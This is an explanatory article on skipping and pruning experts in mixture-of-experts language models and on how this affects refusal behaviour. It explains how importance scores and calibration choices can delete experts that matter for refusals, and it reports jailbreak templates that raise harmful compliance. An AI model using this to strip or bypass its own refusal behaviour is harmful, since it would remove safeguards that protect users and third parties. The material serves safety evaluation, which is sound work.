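# Skipping and Pruning Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models, and the Effect on Safety Behaviour

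## What happens when an expert is skipped or pruned?

In a mixture-of-experts language model, parts of the network consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. This lets a developer build a model with a very large number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) without using all of them on every word. Most recent open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, use this design.

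Engineers can further reduce the computing resources these models need by skipping or pruning experts. Expert skipping leaves out some of the experts that would normally run, while expert pruning permanently deletes experts from the model. Engineers usually check the result with tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Those tests do not cover refusal, which is when a model declines to help with a harmful request.

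### Inside the layer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and a few dozen layers revise that vector in turn. In an ordinary layer, attention first brings in information from the other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones.

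A small additional network, the router, gives every expert a score for the token at hand. In most models a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The router then selects the k experts with the highest scores, a rule known as top-k, and only those run. The layer multiplies the output of each by a gate weight, which it derives from the score, and adds up the results. Some models also have a shared expert, which runs for every token whatever the router selects. Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, write the whole layer as

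$$y(x) = g_s(x)\,f_s(x) + \sum_{i \in T_k(x)} w_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

Here x is the token's vector, T_k(x) is the set of k selected experts, f_i(x) is the output of expert i and w_i(x) is its gate weight. The first term is the shared expert's contribution. Its factor g_s is 1 in some models, while others compute it for each token. Models without shared experts omit this term. The model then adds y(x) to the vector that entered the layer, so the experts adjust that vector rather than replace it.

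Typical models run 8 of their 128 to 512 experts, according to *Don't Skip the Baseline* (Steimle, Elsken and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of skipping methods. The largest figures in the table below come from the model card for *Kimi K3*, by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, and from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), another Chinese laboratory's technical report on two of its models. The other rows show models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested.

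| Model | Experts per layer | k | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284 billion | 13 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
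| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 4 | 1 | 14.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 0 | 20.9 billion | 4.2 billion |

The models in the upper rows are close to the state of the art. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December 2026. The models in the lower rows are far smaller, and some are years old, but they are convenient for experiments because each can run on one graphics card.

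Even in a model with 896 experts, training makes it less likely that some are idle and could be removed without loss. *EMO* (2026), a paper on pretraining mixture-of-experts models, explains that developers add a penalty to the training objective to encourage the router to use all experts about equally. The person or group behind a pruned copy of Kimi K3, runrunway, reports in *Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts* that when 1.92 million tokens of text were run through the original, the router selected every expert in all 92 mixture-of-experts layers at least once.

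### Dropping one expert

Suppose that k is 4 and that a token's selected experts have gate weights of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. These weights sum to 0.65, which is the gate mass. The remaining 0.35 went to experts that the router scored but did not select. Now suppose an engineer skips the fourth expert.

In a model that uses the softmax values without renormalizing them, the other three weights do not change, and the total weight falls from 0.65 to 0.60. The layer's output loses the fourth expert's contribution, and the routed experts together have about 8% less weight relative to the shared expert and the layer's input vector.

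Other models renormalise the selected weights, rescaling them so that they always sum to the same constant, usually one. In such a model, the four weights start at about 0.46, 0.31, 0.15 and 0.08. After the cut, the three remaining weights are about 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Each has risen by about 8%, which keeps the total at one.

The same cut therefore has a different side effect depending on whether the model renormalises, an architectural detail that few users would think to look up. Of the nine models that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied, four renormalise (Qwen3-30B-A3B, GPT-OSS-20B, Moonlight-16B and Ling-lite-1.5) and five do not, including Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

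The gate weight alone does not determine how much the output changes. An expert with a weight of 0.05 may produce a large vector, or one unlike that of any other selected expert. Removing an expert can also change which experts the next layer selects, because that layer's router scores a slightly different vector. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this can happen in 40 of the 43 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that the first three layers select experts by a fixed rule that uses the token's identity and ignores its vector.

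Pruning the fourth expert would affect the same token differently. The router still selects four experts, so the fifth-ranked expert takes its place. Suppose the fifth expert's gate weight was 0.04. With the pruned expert removed from the softmax, the new weights are about 0.32, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.04, and the gate mass is 0.67, slightly higher than before pruning. Removing one expert hardly matters for most tokens, but when half the experts are removed, some tokens will lose nearly all the experts they were previously routed to.

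Merging is a gentler variant of pruning. It replaces several experts with one whose weights combine theirs, for instance as an average. Tokens that would have gone to any of the originals go to the merged expert instead. This expert retains something of each original, but an average of two networks may not behave like either.

### What each method saves

Skipping experts reduces computation and the number of parameters read from GPU memory. It doesn't free any memory, because an expert skipped for one token may be ranked highest for the next. Pruning and merging make the model smaller, but the work per token stays roughly the same because k experts still run.

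One example of skipping is autotrust's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-4E*, a modified copy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that lowers k from 6 to 4 for every token. This uniform form of skipping is called truncation. The model keeps all 284 billion parameters but uses about 11 billion per token instead of about 13 billion. It runs a third fewer experts, but the gain in speed was much smaller. On two tests, the original took 9% and 13% longer to generate its answers. Truncating the model required no retraining, and in vLLM and llama.cpp, two widely used programs for running language models, truncation takes a one-line configuration change.

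The pruned Kimi K3 was made for the other reason, to fit the model into memory. At four bits per parameter, the original's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, but a server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has only 1.13 terabytes. To make the model fit, runrunway deleted 448 of the 896 experts in every mixture-of-experts layer, along with the matching rows of each router, and left the shared experts and the attention mechanism unchanged. This reduced the model to 837 gigabytes. According to runrunway, the hardware determined how many experts to remove, and no measurement of the experts suggested stopping at half.

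How much time skipping an expert saves depends on how the software runs the model. Each request starts with prefill, which processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token of the answer from the last position. Decode then generates the remaining tokens one at a time, with one pass through the model for each. To use the processor better, the software runs many requests together in a batch, so each decode step produces one new token for every request in the batch.

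When the batch is small, a decode step spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory rather than doing arithmetic. It must fetch every expert that at least one token in the batch has selected. If tokens in Qwen1.5-MoE picked their 4 experts out of 60 at random, eight requests would need about 25 different experts in each layer. Lowering k to 3 would reduce that to about 20, a saving of a fifth. A batch of 128 would need practically all 60 either way. Steimle and colleagues point out that arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at still larger batch sizes, where running fewer experts saves time again because there is less to compute. They add that when a model is spread over several processors, running fewer experts also reduces the data the processors send to one another.

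Prefill resembles a large batch because a long prompt brings in hundreds of tokens at once. Lowering k in the configuration reduces the number of experts used per token during prefill as well as generation. The model therefore processes the user's request with fewer experts, and any sign of harmful intent would be in that request.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how researchers test it

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text of almost any kind, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was pretrained on 32 trillion tokens. Developers then train the model to refuse harmful requests, in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations, some of which contain a harmful request and an answer that declines it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and developers score them and adjust the model towards those that scored well. A good scoring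 scheme rewards declining a request for a weapon recipe and penalises declining a question about kitchen knives. *DeepSeek-V4* describes both stages for mathematics, coding and other skills.

Refusal training does not specify which experts should carry the new behaviour, and it usually runs with the full k experts active per token. In that case, the model has not been trained to refuse with fewer experts active, though the same is true of its other abilities, such as arithmetic and French.

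Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured refusal with 472 harmful requests, 159 from a collection called HarmBench and 313 from another called StrongREJECT. They put each request to the model plainly and also inside jailbreak templates, which are standard texts that wrap around a request and discourage the model from refusing it. Testing only plain requests can make a model look safer than it would be with a determined user. The unmodified Qwen1.5-MoE answered 7.6% of the plain requests harmfully, compared with 46.6% under a template that forbids apologies and disclaimers and 79.9% under one that dictates how the answer begins.

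Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a second language model as a judge. This study used Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that labels an answer safe or harmful. The share of requests that get a harmful answer is the harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate. Two people also labelled 587 of the answers without knowing which version of a model had written them, and they agreed with each other on 97.3%. Llama Guard 3 labelled as harmful between 89% and 97% of the answers that these annotators considered only partial compliance. Its harmful compliance rate therefore combines full and partial compliance, and the human labels are a better guide to how serious a change is.

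The effect of skipping or pruning experts is the difference between the original model's answers and the reduced model's answers to the same requests. It helps to count changes in both directions, since ten answers that turn harmful and ten that turn safe leave the overall rate unchanged. The comparison also has to account for chance, because graphics processors do not reproduce a batched computation exactly. Rerunning seven unmodified models with the prompts in a different order shifted the harmful compliance rate by as much as 2.75 percentage points, so a reported change of one or two points from a single run means very little.

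The opposite failure is over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request. XSTest, the usual test for it, contains safe questions, such as how to kill a computer process, that resemble dangerous ones. Without such a test, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

### Why accuracy tests can miss a change

Engineers approve a reduced model by testing it on facts, arithmetic and code. If some part of the computation matters only when a request is harmful, removing it does not lower the scores on these tests. Refusals may also be easier to change than factual answers. A small disturbance will not change a model's answer about the capital of France, because the correct answer is far ahead of the alternatives. But a model that complies with a jailbreak template 46.6% of the time is near the threshold between refusing and complying on many requests, so a small disturbance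 could change its response in either direction. The layer formula does not imply that using fewer experts must reduce refusals, so the effect has to be measured for each model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did find weaker refusal in some models whose accuracy had barely changed.

A test of over-refusal alone doesn't show whether a model still refuses harmful requests. When the same team truncated Qwen1.5-MoE from four experts to three, the share of safe XSTest prompts that it refused fell from 24.0% to 18.8%. This drop could mean that the model got better at recognising safe prompts, or that it became less likely to refuse in general.

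Even average accuracy can obscure changes on individual problems and subjects. autotrust reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solves 157 of 164 programming problems with either six or four experts, but three of the problems it solved with six were not solved with four, and three others were solved only with four. On MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam, the four-expert version scored 3.7 points higher overall but 9.5 points lower in history. Part of the overall gain occurred because the six-expert version more often wrote answers that the scoring script could not read.

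Pruning can damage a model more unevenly. An earlier, more heavily pruned version of the pruned Kimi K3, with 224 experts left per layer, gets stuck repeating one token when a user asks for a short story in Chinese, while its reasoning in English stays coherent. runrunway traced the fault to the text used to choose which experts to keep, which was almost entirely English. An English benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Pruning could damage refusal in the same way if that text contained few harmful requests, and no one would notice until someone made a harmful request.

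runrunway warns that the 448-expert version has been through no benchmark of any kind. autotrust recommends its four-expert setting for production use, on the strength of the programming problems and the multiple-choice exam.

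## How is the importance of an expert estimated?

Engineers give each expert an importance score, which estimates how much performance the model would lose without it, and delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer. Testing every possible selection of experts on every task that matters would be the surest method, but there are far too many selections. REAP is one such importance score, and Kimi-K3-REAP-448experts, the pruned copy of Kimi K3, is named after it.

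Most methods start by running sample text, called calibration data, through the original model. For each token at each layer, they record which experts the router selected, along with those experts' gate weights and output vectors. The methods differ in how they turn these records into an importance score.

An example with two invented experts shows how much that choice matters. On some calibration text, the router selects expert A for 1,000 tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.1 and an output vector with a norm (length) of 2. It selects expert B for only 100 tokens, each with a gate weight of 0.5 and an output vector with a norm of 6.

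### Counting selections

The oldest and simplest score is selection frequency, N_j, the number of calibration tokens for which the router selects expert j. If expert A scores 1,000 and expert B scores 100, the method prunes B.

This rule treats every selection as equally important, but in the example, B's selections change the layer's output much more than A's. Each time B runs, it adds a vector of length 0.5 × 6 = 3 to the output, while A adds one of length 0.2.

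Pruning the least-used experts can harm a model more than pruning experts at random. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Experts are Equal*, pruned Mixtral 8x7B, an early open-weight model with eight experts per layer and k = 2. The original model averaged 67.6% on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning. Deleting two random experts per layer lowered the average to 63.0%, while deleting the two least-used experts per layer lowered it to 60.8%. The version trained to follow instructions also scored lower when pruned by frequency (65.5%) than when pruned at random (67.0%).

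### Trying every combination

Lu and colleagues proposed a search instead. They took 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and stored the input and output of every mixture-of-experts layer. Then, one layer at a time, they tried every possible set of experts to keep and measured how far the layer's output moved from the stored one. The method keeps the set C with the smallest reconstruction error:

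$$\min_{C}\ \lVert F'(x, C) - F(x)\rVert_F \quad \text{with } |C| = r$$

F(x) is the layer's original output for all the stored tokens, F′(x, C) is its output when only the experts in C remain, and r is the number of experts to keep. The subscript F denotes the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared differences.

The search relies on the assumption that if each layer's output barely changes on the calibration text, the model's behaviour will barely change elsewhere. On average this worked fairly well. Across the two versions of Mixtral, deleting two of the eight experts without retraining lowered the average score by about 2.9 points, and deleting four lowered it by about 7.1. But on MMLU, a broad exam among the eight tests, random deletion scored higher than the search in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. Evidently, keeping layer outputs similar on web text did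 not specifically preserve the knowledge that MMLU tests.

There are only 28 ways to remove two experts from eight, and 70 ways to remove four. The search took about 30 minutes for the former and 90 minutes for the latter, or a little over a minute per combination. A layer with 128 experts has about 2.4 × 10³⁷ subsets of 64, and at the same pace the search would take more than 10³¹ years. Lu and colleagues expected their method to become cumbersome at 32 experts per layer. Current models have hundreds, so later methods score experts one by one, or approximate the search. (The same paper also introduced a rule for skipping experts while the model runs.)

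### REAP

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, derived a score from what happens to a layer when one expert disappears. Suppose the router had selected expert j for a token, with gate weight g_j. After the deletion, the router promotes the next-ranked expert, i, with some weight g′_i no larger than g_j. The layer loses the vector g_j f_j and gains g′_i f_i, and the weights of the other selected experts shift slightly to keep the sum at one. Lasby and colleagues treat the swap as the main source of error, and the size of the swap has an upper limit:

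$$\lVert g_j f_j - g'_i f_i \rVert \le g_j\,\big(\lVert f_j\rVert + \lVert f_i\rVert\big)$$

The identity of the replacement varies from token to token, so an engineer can't easily minimise the whole right-hand side. But g_j‖f_j‖ involves only the deleted expert, and a low g_j also shrinks the part that depends on the replacement. REAP, short for Router-weighted Expert Activation Pruning, therefore uses the average of that product:

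$$S_j = \frac{1}{N_j}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

X_j is the set of tokens for which the router selects expert j. Of the invented experts, A scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and B scores 0.5 × 6 = 3.0, so REAP deletes A, whereas pruning by frequency deletes B.

Dividing by N_j keeps the score from growing with the number of tokens an expert receives. Without the division, B would still score higher than A, by 300 to 200, but if B had received only 50 tokens, its total would be 150 and it would score lower, even though it contributed just as much each time it ran. REAP assumes that an expert's importance depends on the size of its contribution on the tokens it receives. The drawback is that REAP can keep a rarely used expert with a strong effect over one that contributes modestly to almost every token.

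Lasby and colleagues tested models from 21 billion to 1 trillion parameters, without retraining. On models of up to about 110 billion parameters, deleting a quarter of the experts with REAP reduced coding accuracy by an average of 1.9%, and deleting half reduced it by 6.9%. The two largest models lost less accuracy after losing half their experts. Qwen3-Coder-480B fell from 63.6% to 61.9% on programming problems, and Kimi-K2 fell from 63.1% to 62.4%. When the researchers scored experts by frequency instead, the same cut left the two models at 1.0% and 5.6%.

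Lasby and colleagues call these coding results near-lossless, but the losses were larger on other tasks. The half-size Kimi-K2 fell from 78.0% to 64.3% on multiple-choice questions, and its success rate on multi-turn tool use fell from 35.5% to 16.4%. The calibration data for these models included programming and tool-use examples.

### Pruning against merging

Before REAP, several papers had found that merging similar experts preserved more accuracy than deleting them. Lasby and colleagues argue that merging has a built-in flaw, because the router can no longer control the merged experts separately.

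Suppose experts i and j become one. For one token the router had given them weights of 0.3 and 0.1, and for another 0.1 and 0.3. The merging methods that Lasby and colleagues examined add the two weights together, so the merged expert gets 0.4 both times and contributes the same blend to both tokens, although the original model had used opposite blends. If r is the share of the pair's weight that goes to expert i, and α is the fixed share of i in the merged expert, the average squared error is

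$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert f_i - f_j\rVert^2\big]$$

No choice of α removes this error unless the router always mixes the two experts in the same proportion or the experts do the same thing. The derivation assumes that averaging two experts' parameters also averages their outputs, which is not exactly true of real experts. Pruning also causes errors, but only on tokens for which the router would have selected the deleted expert, and the router can still weight each surviving expert independently.

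The table shows results for two models after each method removed half the experts. Expert activation norm (EAN) is a pruning score that sums the norms of an expert's outputs over all the tokens routed to it. M-SMoE and HC-SMoE are merging methods.

| Method | Qwen3-30B, code | Qwen3-30B, multiple choice | GLM-4.5-Air, code | GLM-4.5-Air, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.8% | 72.1% | 58.0% | 74.7% |
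| Frequency | 45.2% | 48.3% | 30.8% | 52.1% |
| EAN | 53.0% | 49.3% | 48.7% | 51.1% |
| REAP | 54.1% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 55.4% |
| M-SMoE (merging) | 39.7% | 45.1% | 28.4% | 44.4% |
| HC-SMoE (merging) | 36.4% | 54.2% | 41.9% | 56.4% |

HC-SMoE is the best method on multiple choice for both models but is far behind REAP on code. Multiple-choice tests usually compare the probabilities the model assigns to the given answers, so the model writes nothing. When the model writes a long answer, each token depends on the ones before it, and small errors accumulate. Lasby and colleagues found that as answers got longer, the predictions of merged models drifted away from the original's faster than REAP's did. Earlier papers had tested merging mostly on multiple choice, which made it look better than it was. A refusal is also generated text, so results on generated text are more relevant here.

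The argument against merging applies only to methods that add the gate weights together, as Jha, Hashemzadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *REAM*. Their method avoids this. REAM keeps the experts with the highest REAP scores, blends each remaining expert into a similar one among them, and then deletes the router rows of the absorbed experts, just as pruning does. Most of the kept experts absorb nothing and stay unchanged. With a quarter of Qwen3-30B's experts removed, REAM averaged 69.8% on six tests of generated answers, compared with 68.6% for REAP and 70.9% for the original model. On three larger models, REAM led REAP by about two points.

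One of those six tests, however, is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and REAM's whole lead on Qwen3-30B comes from three of those problems. REAP is slightly ahead on the other five tests, 72.3% to 71.8%. On the larger models, REAM still leads when the competition is excluded, but by less. I think the evidence shows that merging with summed gate weights badly damages generated text, while careful merging and careful pruning perform similarly.

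### One formula for many scores

Frequency, EAN and REAP all use some combination of the same three quantities: how often the router selects an expert, the gate weight it assigns, and the size of the expert's output. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, put them into one formula:

$$S_j(b,\alpha,\beta) = \frac{1}{N_j^{\,b}}\sum_{x \in X_j} g_j(x)^{\alpha}\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert^{\beta}$$

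Setting b to 0 gives a total over the expert's tokens, which grows with how often the expert is used, and setting it to 1 gives an average. The exponents α and β control how much the gate weight and the output norm count, and setting either exponent to 0 removes its factor. The formula also gives scores that nobody had tried, including the mean activation norm (MAN), which is REAP without the gate weight, and the routed contribution norm (RCN), which is REAP without the averaging. SEER, an older score, is the total of an expert's gate weights. The next table shows six of these scores for experts A and B.

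| Score | b, α, β | A | B | Deleted expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0, 0, 0 | 1,000 | 100 | B |
| SEER | 0, 1, 0 | 100 | 50 | B |
| EAN | 0, 0, 1 | 2,000 | 600 | B |
| RCN | 0, 1, 1 | 200 | 300 | A |
| REAP | 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | A |
| MAN | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 6 | A |

Liu and colleagues tested how much each score depends on the calibration text by computing it on web text, programming exercises and mathematics problems, then comparing the lists of experts to delete. Averages gave much more similar lists than totals did, and leaving out the gate weight made the lists more similar still. They conclude that someone who wants a generally capable model should use MAN or its squared version, while someone who cares about one known task should keep the frequency and the gate weight in the score and calibrate on text from that task.

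MoNE is an importance score based on how much an expert's output varies. Different importance scores lead to different results for Qwen3-30B on EvalPlus, a set of programming problems. The original model solves 87.1% of them.

| Score | Web text, 25% deleted | Programming text, 25% deleted | Programming text, 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.0% | 86.2% | 70.0% |
| SEER | 0.3% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
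| EAN | 0.1% | 86.4% | 84.1% |
| MoNE | 0.0% | 85.9% | 84.2% |
| REAP | 59.9% | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| MAN | 86.8% | 87.1% | 85.0% |

When the calibration text matches the test and only a quarter of the experts are removed, the choice of score hardly matters, and even frequency is adequate. When half are removed, the two scores that ignore the experts' outputs do worse than the others. The differences are much larger when the calibration text is web text. Pruning with four of the six scores then destroys the model's ability to program but barely affects its school mathematics, so testing only mathematics would miss the damage. The model pruned by frequency, for example, still gets 90.4% on school mathematics, compared with 92.3% for the original.

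In the web-text experiment, MAN gave the lowest creative-writing result of the six importance scores, 57.0% against 63.2% for frequency. A good importance score also does not make pruning safe for every model. OLMoE, the smallest model in the study, averaged 39.6% across all the tests before pruning. After losing a quarter of its experts, it averaged 18.6% with MAN, which was the best result of any score.

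### Experts that work together

All the scores so far rate each expert separately, although the experts that run for a token add their outputs together. Deleting two experts that often run together leaves a larger gap in the same tokens than deleting two that never meet. Tseng, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, account for this with a method called HOPE. For every pair of experts in a layer, it computes

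$$F_{ij} = \frac{1}{|X_{ij}|}\sum_{x \in X_{ij}} g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\,\lVert f_i(x)\rVert\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert$$

where X_ij is the set of tokens for which the router selects both. When i and j are the same expert, the entry is the average square of the quantity that REAP averages. HOPE then looks for the set of experts with the lowest total, counting each deleted expert's own entry once and each deleted pair's entry twice. This is a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, and an approximate solution takes one or two seconds per layer.

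Suppose three experts have entries of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for themselves. The first two share an entry of 0.8, and the other pairs share entries of 0 because they never run together. If two experts must be deleted, REAP removes the first two because it rates each expert separately and theirs are the lowest ratings. HOPE also counts the shared entries. The total is 1.0 + 1.1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.7 for the first two but only 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 for the first and third, so HOPE removes the first and third.

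HOPE picks the same experts as REAP in practice when its entries for pairs are set to zero, so comparing the two isolates the value of the interactions. Tseng and colleagues ran five methods under 54 conditions, covering three models, two sets of calibration data, several pruning rates and two groups of tests. HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07, and came first in 39% of conditions. REAP came first in 15%, and the frequency method came last in 43 of the 54. HOPE's advantage was larger when 40% or 50% of the experts were deleted. At those rates, it beat REAP every time on a test of fixing problems in real software, by 2.8 points on average and 6.1 at most.

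The improvement is consistent but not large, and HOPE's largest deficit in any condition was 4.5 points. An important limitation is that every entry of F is zero or positive, so HOPE treats the outputs of two experts as reinforcing each other even when the vectors point in opposite directions and partly cancel.

### Whether the other experts can fill the gap

*RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) starts from the direction of the experts' outputs. Suppose three experts have equal gate weights and, for simplicity, produce single numbers instead of vectors. If their outputs are 8, 3 and 10, the layer's output is the average, 7. Deleting the first expert changes the average to 6.5, deleting the second changes it to 9, and deleting the third changes it to 5.5. Deleting the first does the least harm, because the other two still average close to 7.

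If the 10 is changed to −10, the sizes of the outputs and the gate weights stay the same, but the average becomes 1/3 and deleting the 3 now does the least harm. A score that uses only gate weights and norms ranks the experts the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one. REAP would delete the 3 in both, which is the worst choice in the first case.

RAZOR measures how well the remaining experts can replace the deleted one. Let c be the layer's original weighted output, let i be the deleted expert and let r be the one that the router promotes in its place. With w for the gate weights, the output moves by

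$$\delta_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\,(f_i - c) - w_r\,(f_r - c)\rVert}{1 - w_i + w_r}$$

An expert whose output is close to c adds little beyond what the others provide, and a promoted expert makes up for part of the damage if its output resembles that of the lost expert. The score is the root mean square of δ over the tokens that the expert receives, which gives extra weight to tokens where the damage is severe. Computing it requires running only one additional expert per token.

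In every comparison, RAZOR had the highest average score across nine tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 44.8 before pruning. After losing half its experts, it scored 40.1 with RAZOR, 34.5 with REAP and 27.9 with frequency-based pruning. Qwen3.6-35B scored 61.6 before pruning and, with half its experts removed by the same three methods, 58.7, 55.7 and 50.0 respectively. With a quarter of the experts removed, RAZOR led REAP by a little over two points on both models. Song and Zheng give no error margins for individual tests, but RAZOR beat REAP in all 36 pairs of results, which is hard to attribute to chance.

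The formula is exact only when a single expert is deleted from a single layer. When half the experts are removed at once, the promoted expert may itself be missing, and changes in one layer alter the input of the next. A more exact score therefore doesn't always give a better model. Song and Zheng also tested a score that accounts for the rescaled weights but not for the promoted expert. On Qwen3.6-35B, the model pruned with this score matched the original model's predictions less closely than one pruned with a cruder score that accounts for neither.

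Liu and colleagues had considered a similar exact calculation and decided it wasn't worth the trouble. In their tests, the experts picked by the exact damage and by the simple product of gate weight and norm overlapped by about 95% in most cases and by more than 85% in the worst. But they summed both quantities over all tokens, so how often an expert was used affected both totals in the same way, which may explain part of the agreement. The papers on HOPE and RAZOR do not test each other's methods, so nobody can yet say which is better.

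### Replacing an expert with its average output

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MoNE*, look for experts whose output barely depends on the input. If an expert produces almost the same vector every time, the model can store that vector and delete the network that computes it. The score is

$$\phi_i = \lVert \sigma_i \rVert \cdot \bar{g}_i$$

where σ_i contains the standard deviation of each number in the expert's output, and ḡ_i is its average gate weight, both over the tokens that it receives. MoNE deletes the experts with the lowest scores and puts each one's average output in its place. The router keeps all its rows, and when it selects a deleted expert, the layer adds the stored vector, multiplied by the gate weight. A and B can't be ranked by this score, because their gate weights and norms don't reveal how much their outputs vary.

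Zhang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the experts in five models and measured accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and common sense. MoNE beat the other methods by up to 2.72 points, and Qwen2-57B lost only 0.14 points. They did not test coding or mathematics, or compare MoNE with REAP. The drop to 0.0% in the table of programming results is a reason for caution, but it tests only MoNE's importance score, because Liu and colleagues deleted the chosen experts without using the stored vectors that make up the other half of the method.

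### Recalibrating the router

Pruning removes experts that the router was trained to choose among. Even when all of a token's usual experts remain, changes in earlier layers can lead the router to select others. *Is Retraining-Free Enough?* (Hyeon and Do, 2026) found that pruned, merged and otherwise compressed versions of Qwen3-30B selected fewer and fewer of the same experts as the original model in deeper layers.

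One remedy is to retrain only the pruned model's routers. This method runs the same text through the original and the pruned model, then adjusts the routers to reduce the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to each possible next token. The routers learn which of the remaining experts best reproduce the original's predictions. In Qwen3-30B, the routers contain about 0.04% of the parameters, and the training took about two hours.

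Recalibration improved most test results for Qwen3-30B with 80 of 128 experts left in each layer, but helped Mixtral much less. A Mixtral router chooses 2 experts from 8, which allows 28 combinations. A Qwen3 router chooses 8 from 128, which allows 1.4 trillion, so it has many more ways to work around a missing expert. Recalibration did nothing for models whose scores had already fallen to near zero, because it can redirect tokens to a remaining expert that does a similar job but can't restore an ability that no remaining expert has.

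### An expert that matters only for harmful requests

Suppose a model has an expert, H, that the router uses mainly for harmful requests, and the calibration data contains no such requests. The formulas determine what importance score H would get, whether or not real models have such experts.

If the router never selects H on the calibration text, frequency, SEER and EAN all give it a score of zero, so it is among the first experts removed. In the search by Lu and colleagues, deleting H on its own changes none of the stored outputs, so the deletion appears harmless. HOPE sets the entry for experts that never run together to zero, and H's own entry is also zero. REAP, MAN, RAZOR and MoNE average over the tokens that an expert receives, so they have no average for H. The result then depends on the value the programmer chose for that case, and a default of zero would again make H the first to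 be removed.

H more likely runs occasionally on harmless text, since the routers of the unpruned Kimi K3 used every expert. Suppose H receives 10 calibration tokens, with a gate weight of 0.03 and an output norm of 6, and that its gate weight on harmful requests would be 0.5. Frequency deletes H before A, because H receives 10 tokens and A receives 1,000. REAP also deletes H first, because H's score of 0.03 × 6 = 0.18 is just below A's 0.2, although H would contribute 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 on a harmful request. MAN does not use the gate weight, so it keeps H, which scores 6 to A's 2.

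MAN would keep H only if H's output also happened to be large on harmless text, which nothing guarantees. Liu and colleagues found encouraging stability across web text, code and mathematics, but none of those samples was chosen to represent harmful requests. The more elaborate methods have the same limitation. HOPE can't detect that H works closely with another expert on harmful requests if the two are rarely active together on other text. RAZOR may show that the other experts replace H well on a cooking question, but that doesn't mean they could on a request for a weapon. MoNE would store H's average output on harmless text and use it for harmful requests too. Recalibrating the router on the same text wouldn't correct this, because the training would include no examples of the original model refusing.

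Song and Zheng, who left safety-related text out of their calibration data, warn that pruning can change a model's safety behaviour even when its test scores do not fall. Adding harmful requests to the calibration data is the obvious precaution, but how much it helps depends on which score is used to rank the experts. If these requests send another 100 tokens to H with a gate weight of 0.5, its REAP score rises from 0.18 to about 2.7, and H would not be deleted before A. Its frequency rises only to 110, still far below A's 1,000, so an engineer who ranks experts by frequency would still delete H first.

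## How do skipping methods decide which experts to run?

Unlike a pruning method, a skipping method decides which experts to run for each token, after the router has scored them and before any of them runs. It can use only the gate weights and whatever the engineer measured or trained in advance, because getting an expert's output for that token would require the computation that skipping is supposed to save.

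Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, derive how far a layer's output moves when some experts are missing and the layer renormalises the gate weights of the rest. Let α be the share of the gate mass that belonged to the skipped experts, and let m_kept and m_skipped be the average outputs of the two groups, weighted by gate weight. The original output is (1 − α) m_kept + α m_skipped and the new output is m_kept, so the change is

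$$\lVert y-\hat{y}\rVert = \alpha\,\lVert m_{\text{skipped}}-m_{\text{kept}}\rVert$$

The router supplies α without extra computation. The distance between the two averages is unknown until the experts have run, and skipping methods differ largely in what they assume about it.

### Using only the router's scores

Truncation runs a fixed number of the highest-ranked experts for each token, say six instead of eight, however much weight the others had. It needs no calibration data, and the engineer knows beforehand how many experts each token will use. For models that also turn images into tokens, Steimle and colleagues set separate numbers for text and images. Where the model normally runs eight experts, they recommend six for text tokens and one or two for image tokens.

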